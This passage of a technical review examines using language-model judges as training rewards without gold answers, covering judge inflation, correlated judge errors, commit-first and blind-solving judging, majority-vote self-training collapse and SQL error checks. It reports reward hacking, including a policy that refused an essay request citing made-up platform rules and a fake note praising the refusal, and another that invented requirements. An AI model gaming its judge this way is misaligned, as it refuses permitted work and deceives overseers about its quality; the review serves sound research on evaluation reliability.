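The inflation in the judge's scores came from training on the judge's reward, not from DPO itself. As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers for matching the gold answer. The gap then changed by less than one percentage point, while training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points in the same comparison.

Even with perfectly accurate rewards, accuracy in the control rose by only about 3 points. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that a policy can't learn from a judge that has no reference, although the inflated pass rate is still a clear failure.

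Another possibility is that training had made the model a more lenient judge, since the same model wrote and graded the answers. Zhou checked this by having an untrained copy of the judge grade the new answers to 128 of the questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same experiment with larger models, the rate rose from 44% to 93% at 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The judge was the same before and after, so the wrong answers themselves must have become more convincing.

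The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

### Would a different judge notice?

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge would still catch its mistakes. Zhou had four other models grade the same answers, without further training. The last two columns show how much more often each judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones, in percentage points.

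| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Difference, before | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 36.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 37.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 31.1 | 8.6 |

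All of these judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy had never trained against them. Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, but a Qwen policy trained with Llama as the judge still ended with a gap of 0.40.

The last row shows a panel of judges from three model families that accepts an answer only if all three do. This is the strictest way to combine their votes, but the panel still let through 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. In this run it was barely stricter than Llama alone.

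The panel failed for two reasons. First, the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors before training had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764, or 24%, of the wrong answers, but the actual figure was 44%. Second, training made each judge worse. At their error rates after training, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers even if their errors had been independent.

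Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training the policy to satisfy three judges at once seems to have pushed it towards answers that convince judges in general.

### Why voting doesn't help

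Zhou proves a result that explains this under certain assumptions. Each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, and for answers of a given plausibility, the judges' votes are independent. The votes can be combined by any monotone rule, such as majority voting or unanimity, where an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The panel's chance of accepting a wrong answer then also rises with plausibility. If each judge is almost certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, so is the panel.

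For example, suppose that half of the wrong answers look bad and half look good. Each of three judges accepts a bad-looking answer 10% of the time and a good-looking one 90% of the time, so each accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead, they do so 36.5% of the time, because they tend to accept the same good-looking answers. If training makes all the wrong answers look good, the figure rises to 72.9%.

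A stricter voting rule lowers these numbers, but it also rejects more correct answers and can't identify a wrong answer that every judge accepts.

The result depends on the assumption of a shared sense of plausibility. A judge that ran the code or solved the problem itself would be responding to something other than plausibility. The measurements only partly fit the assumption, since the judges' verdicts on wrong answers after training were only moderately correlated (0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means that two judges always agree).

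Judges share mistakes even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

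$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same formula, applied to the correlations that Zhou measured, gives that three-judge panel the equivalent of between 1.7 and 1.9 independent votes on wrong answers.

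Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, and its best single judge was right 71.8%. A simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and a judge that sided with a large minority was counted as wrong. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only about 91% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

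### Picking the best of sixteen

A policy can exploit a judge without any training. In best-of-16 selection, a model writes 16 answers and the judge picks one. Zhou tried this on 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B both wrote and judged the answers, and hidden unit tests served as the check.

With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

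Part of this growth is unavoidable because a judge that accepts nearly half of wrong programs will usually accept at least one of 16, which raises the pass rate of its selections. The more informative result is that selection barely improved the programs. The improvement from a perfect judge would depend on how many problems had at least one working program among the 16.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 38 points on the same programs. For some other judges, the wording of the prompt affected the pass rate more than the programs themselves did. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate was 11 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a more lenient one.

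The problem also appeared in competition mathematics. A Mistral model that chose among 16 of its own answers to each of 30 problems had a gap of 35 points, although many of the answers were incomplete or unreadable.

### When does the gap stay small?

The formula implies that a policy with few wrong answers can't have a large gap, and the results are consistent with this. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and training left a gap of only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy.

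This doesn't mean the judge was better at spotting errors. In the 84% case, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

Low accuracy doesn't guarantee inflation either. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, starting from an accuracy of 24%. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any run. A developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that the setup was safe. Llama-3.1-8B also showed less inflation as its own judge, probably because it started out strict, accepting only 13% of its wrong answers.

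All the policies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the format was designed to handicap them. Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. In the main experiment, the policy was therefore often wrong about questions that the judge could have answered. In practice, a policy usually has low accuracy because the task is hard, so the judge may not be able to solve it either.

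The handicap may also exaggerate the problem, because it left the judge's ability unused. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers after training. Commit-first judging, which makes the judge write its own answer first, reduced this to about 1%.

### When self-reward helps

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (later retitled *RLSR*). One of their tasks was the number puzzle Countdown, where the policy might make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. The policy was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model.

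With the best of four judge prompts, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, about as much as it gained from training with a program that checked the answers. With the other three prompts, it learned to trick the judge, and its true performance suffered.

The team found the good prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce false positives. They could tell whether this was working because a program can check Countdown answers. So although the reward itself used no reference answers, choosing the prompt depended on knowing which answers were correct. Without gold answers or a checking program, it would have been hard to tell the good prompt from the three bad ones, since the judge's own scores rise either way.

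They also trained the same model to solve integrals on about 9,000 variants of questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached 43% on the competition's qualifying exam, an 8% improvement and just ahead of GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points. In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger policy, which improved from 50% to 67%. As a judge, GPT-4o was also harder to trick and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

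The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhou: main experiment | Simonds and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Maths questions in words | Countdown and integrals |
| What the judge saw | Question, answer and short working | Question and answer only |
| How to check an answer | Solve the question | Do the sum, or differentiate the answer |
| Could the policy reason first? | No | Yes |
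| Wrong answers accepted at the start | 65% | About 10% on simple integrals |
| Training method | DPO | GRPO |

The most important difference is probably whether a judge can easily check an answer without solving the problem. It can for Countdown answers and integrals, as with a completed sudoku. A word problem is more like the question about Lee's orders, where checking the answer takes most of the work of finding it.

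The policies also differed in how they could earn reward. In Countdown, the policy's responses grew longer as it learned to search for solutions, so it could increase its reward by finding correct ones. Zhou's policy couldn't reason before answering, and learning to write convincing answers may have been much easier for it than learning to answer correctly.

Keeping the judge fixed doesn't explain the difference. Zhou's policy produced answers that fooled an untrained copy of the judge, and the three Countdown prompts that failed also used a fixed judge. Neither paper varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

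A judge that is much stronger than the policy also seems to help. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that saw no reference. The policy did better than one trained with a program that checked answers against a key, especially on problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The researchers had first trained the judge on the policy's outputs, labelled right or wrong by an even larger model, and they consider a large difference in ability between judge and policy essential. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a specially trained 27-billion-parameter judge and matched the results of training on an answer key, although the judge's scores became overconfident on problems the policy mostly failed.

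### Do judges that reason fix the problem?

Zhou's judge could write only 256 tokens per verdict, so more reasoning might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions, which usually have no single right answer.

A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for the missing gold answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, reasoned first. Each judge's scores were then used to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored their responses to 1,000 new instructions.

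The judges that didn't reason all failed in the same way. Most policies eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse, and penalising the policy for drifting too far from its original version didn't prevent it.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores kept rising. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly at first, then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Judging by these scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem.

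Then the researchers read the responses. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, replied that platform rules didn't allow it to write essays. It added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up set of rules that banned exactly this request. gpt-oss-120b gave the response a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

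The judge already had instructions to give very low scores to responses designed to manipulate it. The researchers added rules aimed at this trick, but it still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. This second policy had learned to invent extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

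Using judges that reasoned changed which tricks the policy learned, and the new tricks also fooled stronger judges. This may be because the small judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and so missed the same flaws. Policies trained against reasoning judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored badly with gpt-oss-120b, as did policies trained against judges that didn't reason.

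These results show the risk of checking one judge with another. Zhou's hidden check set would have exposed a policy that refused to answer, because a refusal doesn't match the gold answer. Liu and colleagues had to read the responses to find out what had happened.

Testing the judges before training wouldn't have given much warning. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement:

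| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High, through manipulation |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High, through manipulation |
| 4B, reasoning not learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.1 | Low |
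| 8B, reasoning not learned from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Low |

The judge with the highest agreement still produced policies that collapsed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement didn't.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar mismatch on medical questions with detailed scoring criteria. Two judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, each agreed with three leading models at an F1 of about 0.76. A Qwen3-8B policy trained on Gemma's verdicts was among the best in the study, but one trained on Qwen3-8B's own verdicts ended up worse than before training. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers didn't repeat the runs in a controlled way and used the same three leading models to score the policies. Agreement did help identify very weak judges, and several cheap judges worked almost as well as the best one tested.

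## Can a model supply the missing reference by solving the task itself?

Zhou's judge accepted most of the policy's wrong answers, although it could have solved nearly all of the questions itself. If it solved each question first, it could use its own answer in place of a gold reference. How well this works depends on when the judge solves the question and what it bases its verdict on.

### Three ways to make the judge solve the problem

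A recompute prompt gives the judge the question and the policy's answer together. It instructs the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if unsure. For the question about Lee's orders, the judge would read the answer 20 and its working, redo the calculation and give a score, but nothing ensures that the score agrees with the calculation.

Commit-first judging also shows the judge the policy's answer, but the judge must first write "My answer:" followed by its own result. It then compares the two and accepts the policy's answer only if they match. If the judge wrote 30 and the policy answered 20, the judge rejects the answer, however good the policy's working looks.

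In blind solving, the judge receives only the question and writes its own answer. The policy's answer passes if it matches the judge's. Since the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, a developer can reuse it as an answer key for every sample the policy writes for that question.

Zhou tried all three with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on the convincing answers that the policy had learned to write:

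| Method | Can the judge see the policy's answer while solving? | What decides the verdict | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | Yes | The judge's score | 90.6% |
| Recompute prompt | Yes | The judge's score | 71.9% |
| Commit-first judging | Yes | A match with the judge's answer | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | No | A match with the judge's answer | 1.0% |

The two middle rows come from a sample of 128 questions, where 1.2% is about one wrong answer. The other rows cover the full test set. On the policy's answers from before training, blind solving also accepted 1.2% of the wrong ones, and it accepted 97% of the correct ones, so its low error rate didn't come from rejecting everything.

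Telling the judge to solve the problem achieved little by itself. The ordinary prompt already told it to "solve the problem independently" when it had no answer key. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which the answer shown to the judge influences its verdict unless it has already committed to its own answer. In the commit-first test, the judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time while it could see the policy's answer, so merely seeing a wrong answer didn't stop it from solving the problem.

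But commit-first judging changes both the order of work and the rule for accepting answers, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The judge may also benefit from a larger token limit. In a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

### Blind solving as the reward

Zhou also repeated the training with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, at the start or after training. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. Ordinary scoring by Gemma itself had inflated the pass rate in three of five runs.

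Blind solving prevented the reward from becoming misleading, but the policies' accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat. Gold answers had barely helped in this set-up either, so a policy might learn more from a blind solver under better conditions.

### The independence bound

How often can a judge that works this way accept a wrong answer? Take only the questions that the policy got wrong, and let s be the share of them that the judge solves correctly. Then the false-positive rate f satisfies

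$$f \le 1 - s$$

The judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. If the judge accepts a wrong answer from the policy, its own answer must also be wrong, so every false positive comes from a question that the judge failed to solve. The false positive rate is usually lower than the limit because the judge and the policy can make different mistakes.

If Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the questions, the limit is 7%. Out of 100 wrong answers from the policy, the judge would fail to solve about seven of the questions, and the measured rate of 1.2% means it made the same mistake as the policy on about one. The recompute prompt's 71.9% is about ten times the limit, so the judge could not have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matches.

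If the judge answers independently of the policy, a developer can estimate s in advance by giving the judge the questions alone. If the judge can see the policy's answer and is swayed by it, the judge's committed answers will be less accurate than that test suggested.

The bound also gives less protection when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the policy gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the judge gets 100 wrong. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly, 40 of them fall among the policy's 400, so the judge can accept at most 10% of the policy's wrong answers. If all 100 fall among those 400, the limit rises to 25%, although the judge's overall accuracy is still 90%. If both models also give the same wrong answer to each of those 100 questions, the judge accepts all 100 answers, and training would reinforce those mistakes.

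Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for a simpler case, in which two models decide whether claims are true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%, when the weaker model makes all of the better one's mistakes. True-or-false claims are a hard case because two models that are both wrong must agree, whereas on a maths problem they can give different wrong answers.

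Choosing a judge from a different model family may do little to stop it from accepting the same false claims as the model it judges. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

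Other evidence supports using diverse models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and that less similar models were more useful as checkers. Picking the most accurate judge available also has a drawback, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

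### Judges that can't solve the task

If a judge's own answer is usually wrong, committing to it can make the grading worse. Zhou found this in the test where a judge picked one of 16 programs. Exact matching was impossible because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Instead, the judge sketched its own algorithm before scoring or, in a second version, wrote a complete program. The table shows the judge-truth gap for the chosen programs, in percentage points.

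| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Own sketch first | Own program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 30.8 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them widened its gap, while the 8-billion-parameter judge improved. Zhou concludes that committing first helps every judge above the smallest size, but of those judges, only the 8-billion-parameter one has an ordinary score for comparison. Its gap still stayed above 20 points, so some ability at the task wasn't enough to make its scores reliable.

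Much stronger models have the same problem. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python functions and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. Each run had twelve rounds of eight programs, and the two best programs in each round became starting points for the next. Half of a program's score came from unit tests and half from the judge. A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the programs worked.

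The version of commit-first judging here is close to blind solving, because the judge solved each task once before any scoring began. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, out of 96 in each of two runs:

| Task | Judge's own solution | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Right | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | Wrong | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

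The first task was to join intervals that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3. The winning program also joined 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The ordinary judge described what the faulty line did and cited the line as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging eliminated the problem.

On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations and passed only 66.7% of the hidden tests. In one run, the programs that survived the search passed the same 66.7%, even though their score from the tests and the judge was 0.99. The search had apparently converged on the judge's mistake. In the other run, they passed 95.8%. On two further tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there were no errors for either kind of judge to miss.

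The success on the first task may have been partly luck. When Gozel asked Opus to solve it three times, it succeeded only once. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. A more expensive judge isn't always better at a particular task. Testing this in advance cost pennies, but it required hidden tests, which a developer without gold answers would have to write.

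Few developers seem to use commit-first judging so far. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular software frameworks and found none that used it. In nine, the judge was instructed to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view. All nine contained the same typo, which showed that they came from the same prompt.

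### Letting the policy vote

A developer can also use the policy's most common answer as the reference, without a separate judge. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without their gold answers. The policy wrote 64 answers to each question, and the most common one became the reference. They then used GRPO to train the policy on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise.

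Suppose the policy gives eight answers to the question about Lee's orders, where the right answer is 30. In the first group below, most answers are right, and in the second, most come from mistakenly averaging item prices.

| Group | Answer | Times given | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 30 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | 20 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
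| | 15 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Majority wrong | 20 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| | 30 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| | 15 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

In the first group, the vote works exactly as well as the gold answer. In the second, it makes the common mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. The independence bound is of little help here, because the reference is the answer the policy already gives most often.

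Even so, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%. The trained model's individual answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it had learned more than to repeat them. The method worked less well where the model had less relevant knowledge. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. For a smaller model, the gains fell from 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 17 on the hardest.

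Zuo and colleagues point out that this could work on AIME, where the majority was right on only 37% of the questions at the start, because 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. So even when the reference was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly got zero reward.

That 92% makes the reward look better than it is. If a share f of the group gives the most common answer, GRPO assigns each of those answers an advantage of

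$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This is about +2.2 when f is 16.6%, but only +0.33 when f is 90%. So the less the samples agree, the more strongly training reinforces each one that matches the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses this by giving positive reward only when one answer is clearly ahead. When none is, the model learns only from answers that are probably wrong.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

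Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines many questions, and less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to a question comes from that question's own reward. If wrong votes push the policy in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of right votes add up.

They tested this by comparing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. A cosine of 1 means an update points in the same direction as one based on gold answers, and 0 means the two are unrelated. On all five models, the estimated cosine for majority voting was within error of 1. Randomly reversing 30% of the gold rewards didn't change the direction either. But when the reversals followed a rule, favouring short wrong answers over long correct ones, reversing 20% of the rewards cut the cosine to 0.29,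 and reversing about 30% made it negative.

This matters for AI judges because a judge's preferences tend to be similar across questions. If it favors short, tidy answers, its mistakes all push in the same direction, and a larger batch doesn't help. For an ordinary reward model, the deviation was measurable but small, with a cosine of 0.98.

Training can move in a good direction at each step and still not reach the same final result as training on gold answers. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the policy's own majority answer was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7%. Training on gold answers raised that figure to 84.5%. These runs were too short to show the effect of longer training.

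### Collapse

Over longer training, the vote tends to reinforce whatever the policy already prefers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that if the most common answer to a question stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. In the paper's idealised update, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. If the constant is 2 and the answer starts at 62.5%, its probability rises to 77%, then 87%, then 93%, whether the answer is 30 or 20. Real updates take smaller steps.

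The policy can also agree with itself much more easily by giving the same answer to every question. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model came to answer almost every question with "1". The reward rose nearly to its maximum while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other samples also ended in 0, so it got full reward.

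*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports the same collapse on a large set of competition problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first kept pace with training on gold answers. By its peak, after 400 to 600 steps, it had achieved about 75% of what training on gold answers eventually did. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, so the reward can't be used to detect the collapse. The paper suggests stopping at the peak, which can be identified with a small set of questions that have gold answers.

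He and colleagues tried many settings, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable ones. Training set size mattered more. With 32 or 128 questions, the policy stayed stable for all 600 steps of the experiment, but with 512 or more, it learned to exploit the reward. They suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few questions without changing much else, which would make the method safer for its original use on small test sets.

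Training on 32 questions improved scores on other tests even when nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The improvement is hard to interpret because Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the right format.

Accuracy can also fall on individual questions while the average rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question through training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the questions, while the policy newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Most of the improvement came from more consistent answers to questions it could already solve. The share of questions on which accuracy fell depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for a small Llama model but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the questions reliably.

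Wilson and colleagues got a more encouraging result. After training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult problems where it had previously been wrong. But the runs were short, and the policy hadn't trained on those problems, so training hadn't directly reinforced its mistakes on them.

Several newer methods try to limit the damage:

- Lin, Kuai and colleagues monitor how often the most common answer to a question changes. While it is still changing, they reduce the rewards and give some credit to less common answers. Once it settles after a contest, they skip many of the updates. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 42.3% with plain voting to 45.5%.
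- *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, so that only the reasoning before it learns from the vote. This avoided the collapse to "1".
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings in an outside tool to verify answers, which can overturn a popular mistake.

Only the last of these adds information the policy didn't already have. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the vote's error into two parts. One comes from drawing too few samples, and drawing more reduces it. The other arises when the policy's most likely answer is wrong, which in general can't be detected from the samples without outside supervision.

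### Answers that can be matched

Both blind solving and voting need final answers that a program can extract and compare. This is easy for numbers, but two good summaries of the same article will almost never match word for word, so a blind solver would reject nearly all good summaries and a vote would have no majority. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or tests before reading the output, but leaves this to future work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes attempts to compare how solutions reach their answers as well as the answers, but these still measure agreement rather than correctness.

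SQL falls in between. Two correct queries for Lee's average can look quite different, so a judge that used one as its reference would reject the other if it compared their text. But both queries would return the same result.

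## What can be checked about a database query when no gold query exists?

A developer without a gold query can still use the database to test a query in ways that have no equivalent for a summary or an essay. Some of these tests take milliseconds, while others need several calls to a language model. The wrong query from the shop example, which averages item prices and returns 20 instead of 30, is hard for all of these tests to catch because it looks ordinary.

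### Does the query run?

The cheapest test is to parse the query and run it. The wrong query passes.

Most of the wrong queries that good text-to-SQL systems write still run. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examined the queries that four systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for BIRD's development set. DIN-SQL, the weakest system, got 989 questions wrong, and 16% of those queries failed to run. The shares for the next two systems were 14% and 5%. CHESS, the strongest, got 497 questions wrong, and only seven of those queries failed to run. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) similarly found that whether a query runs is uninformative about whether it is correct.

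### Nine checks on the database

SQLens checks a query for 14 warning signs. Nine need only the query, the database and some simple rules. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and the last column is the share of wrong queries that the detector flagged, not counting wrong queries that didn't run. The ranges cover the four systems on BIRD.

| Detector | What triggers it | Precision | Wrong queries flagged |
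|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | The result is empty, or a whole column is zeros or missing values | 98–100% | 7–37% |
| Empty filter | A condition such as `customer = 'Lee'` matches no rows | 76–96% | 8–47% |
| Invalid join | The query joins two columns that the database's keys don't connect | 93–100% | 0.1–2% |
| Unneeded tables | The query joins more tables than it needs | 46–74% | 9–16% |
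| Similar tables | Another table contains the same columns | 63–73% | 5–6% |
| Ambiguous value | A value also appears in another column that seems to fit the question better | 39–66% | 5–7% |
| Odd grouping | `GROUP BY` appears without a sum, count or other calculation | 40–69% | 0.2–5% |
| Ambiguous subquery | The query uses `=` with a subquery that returns several rows | 76% (one system) | 3% |
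| Many subqueries | The query contains more than three | 33–100% | 0.2–10% |

One BIRD question asks how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The answer is 26, but a generated query returned 0. It filtered for "jesenik" and "Female", while the database stores these values as "Jesenik" and "F". It also joined client numbers to account numbers, which are unrelated. With both filters corrected, the query would have returned 23, which looks as believable as 26. Only the detectors that examine joins would still have flagged it.

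None of the nine detectors flags the wrong query in the shop example. Lee has two orders, so the filter matches some rows. The join uses the order number, which is the right key, and the query needs both tables. The result, 20, is neither empty nor zero. The query averages the wrong values, and only the ambiguous-value detector uses the question.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate that the nine detectors together take about 30 milliseconds per query and detect 45 to 60% of the wrong queries that run. This detection range is too high. It matches the sum of the separate detectors' shares (45.5% for CHESS and 59.6% for a simple prompt), which counts a query twice if two detectors flag it. That must happen often, because an empty filter usually leads to an empty result. The same sum for DIN-SQL, which the range leaves out, would be 117%. The true figure for CHESS is between 13%, the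 share that the best single detector flagged, and 45.5%.

They also put the precision of all 14 detectors between 38% and 100%, excluding the simple prompt, for which one detector's warnings were right only 29% of the time. Precision also depends on the dataset. Warnings about abnormal results were almost always right on BIRD but only 59% to 74% of the time on Spider, perhaps because more of Spider's questions have an empty correct answer.

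### Adding a language model

The other five detectors come from a single call to a language model, which Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate takes half a second. The model checks whether the query contradicts the hints, whether the hints are sufficient, whether other columns would fit equally well, and whether the query looks correct overall. It also matches each part of the question to a part of the query and labels each match as confident or not.

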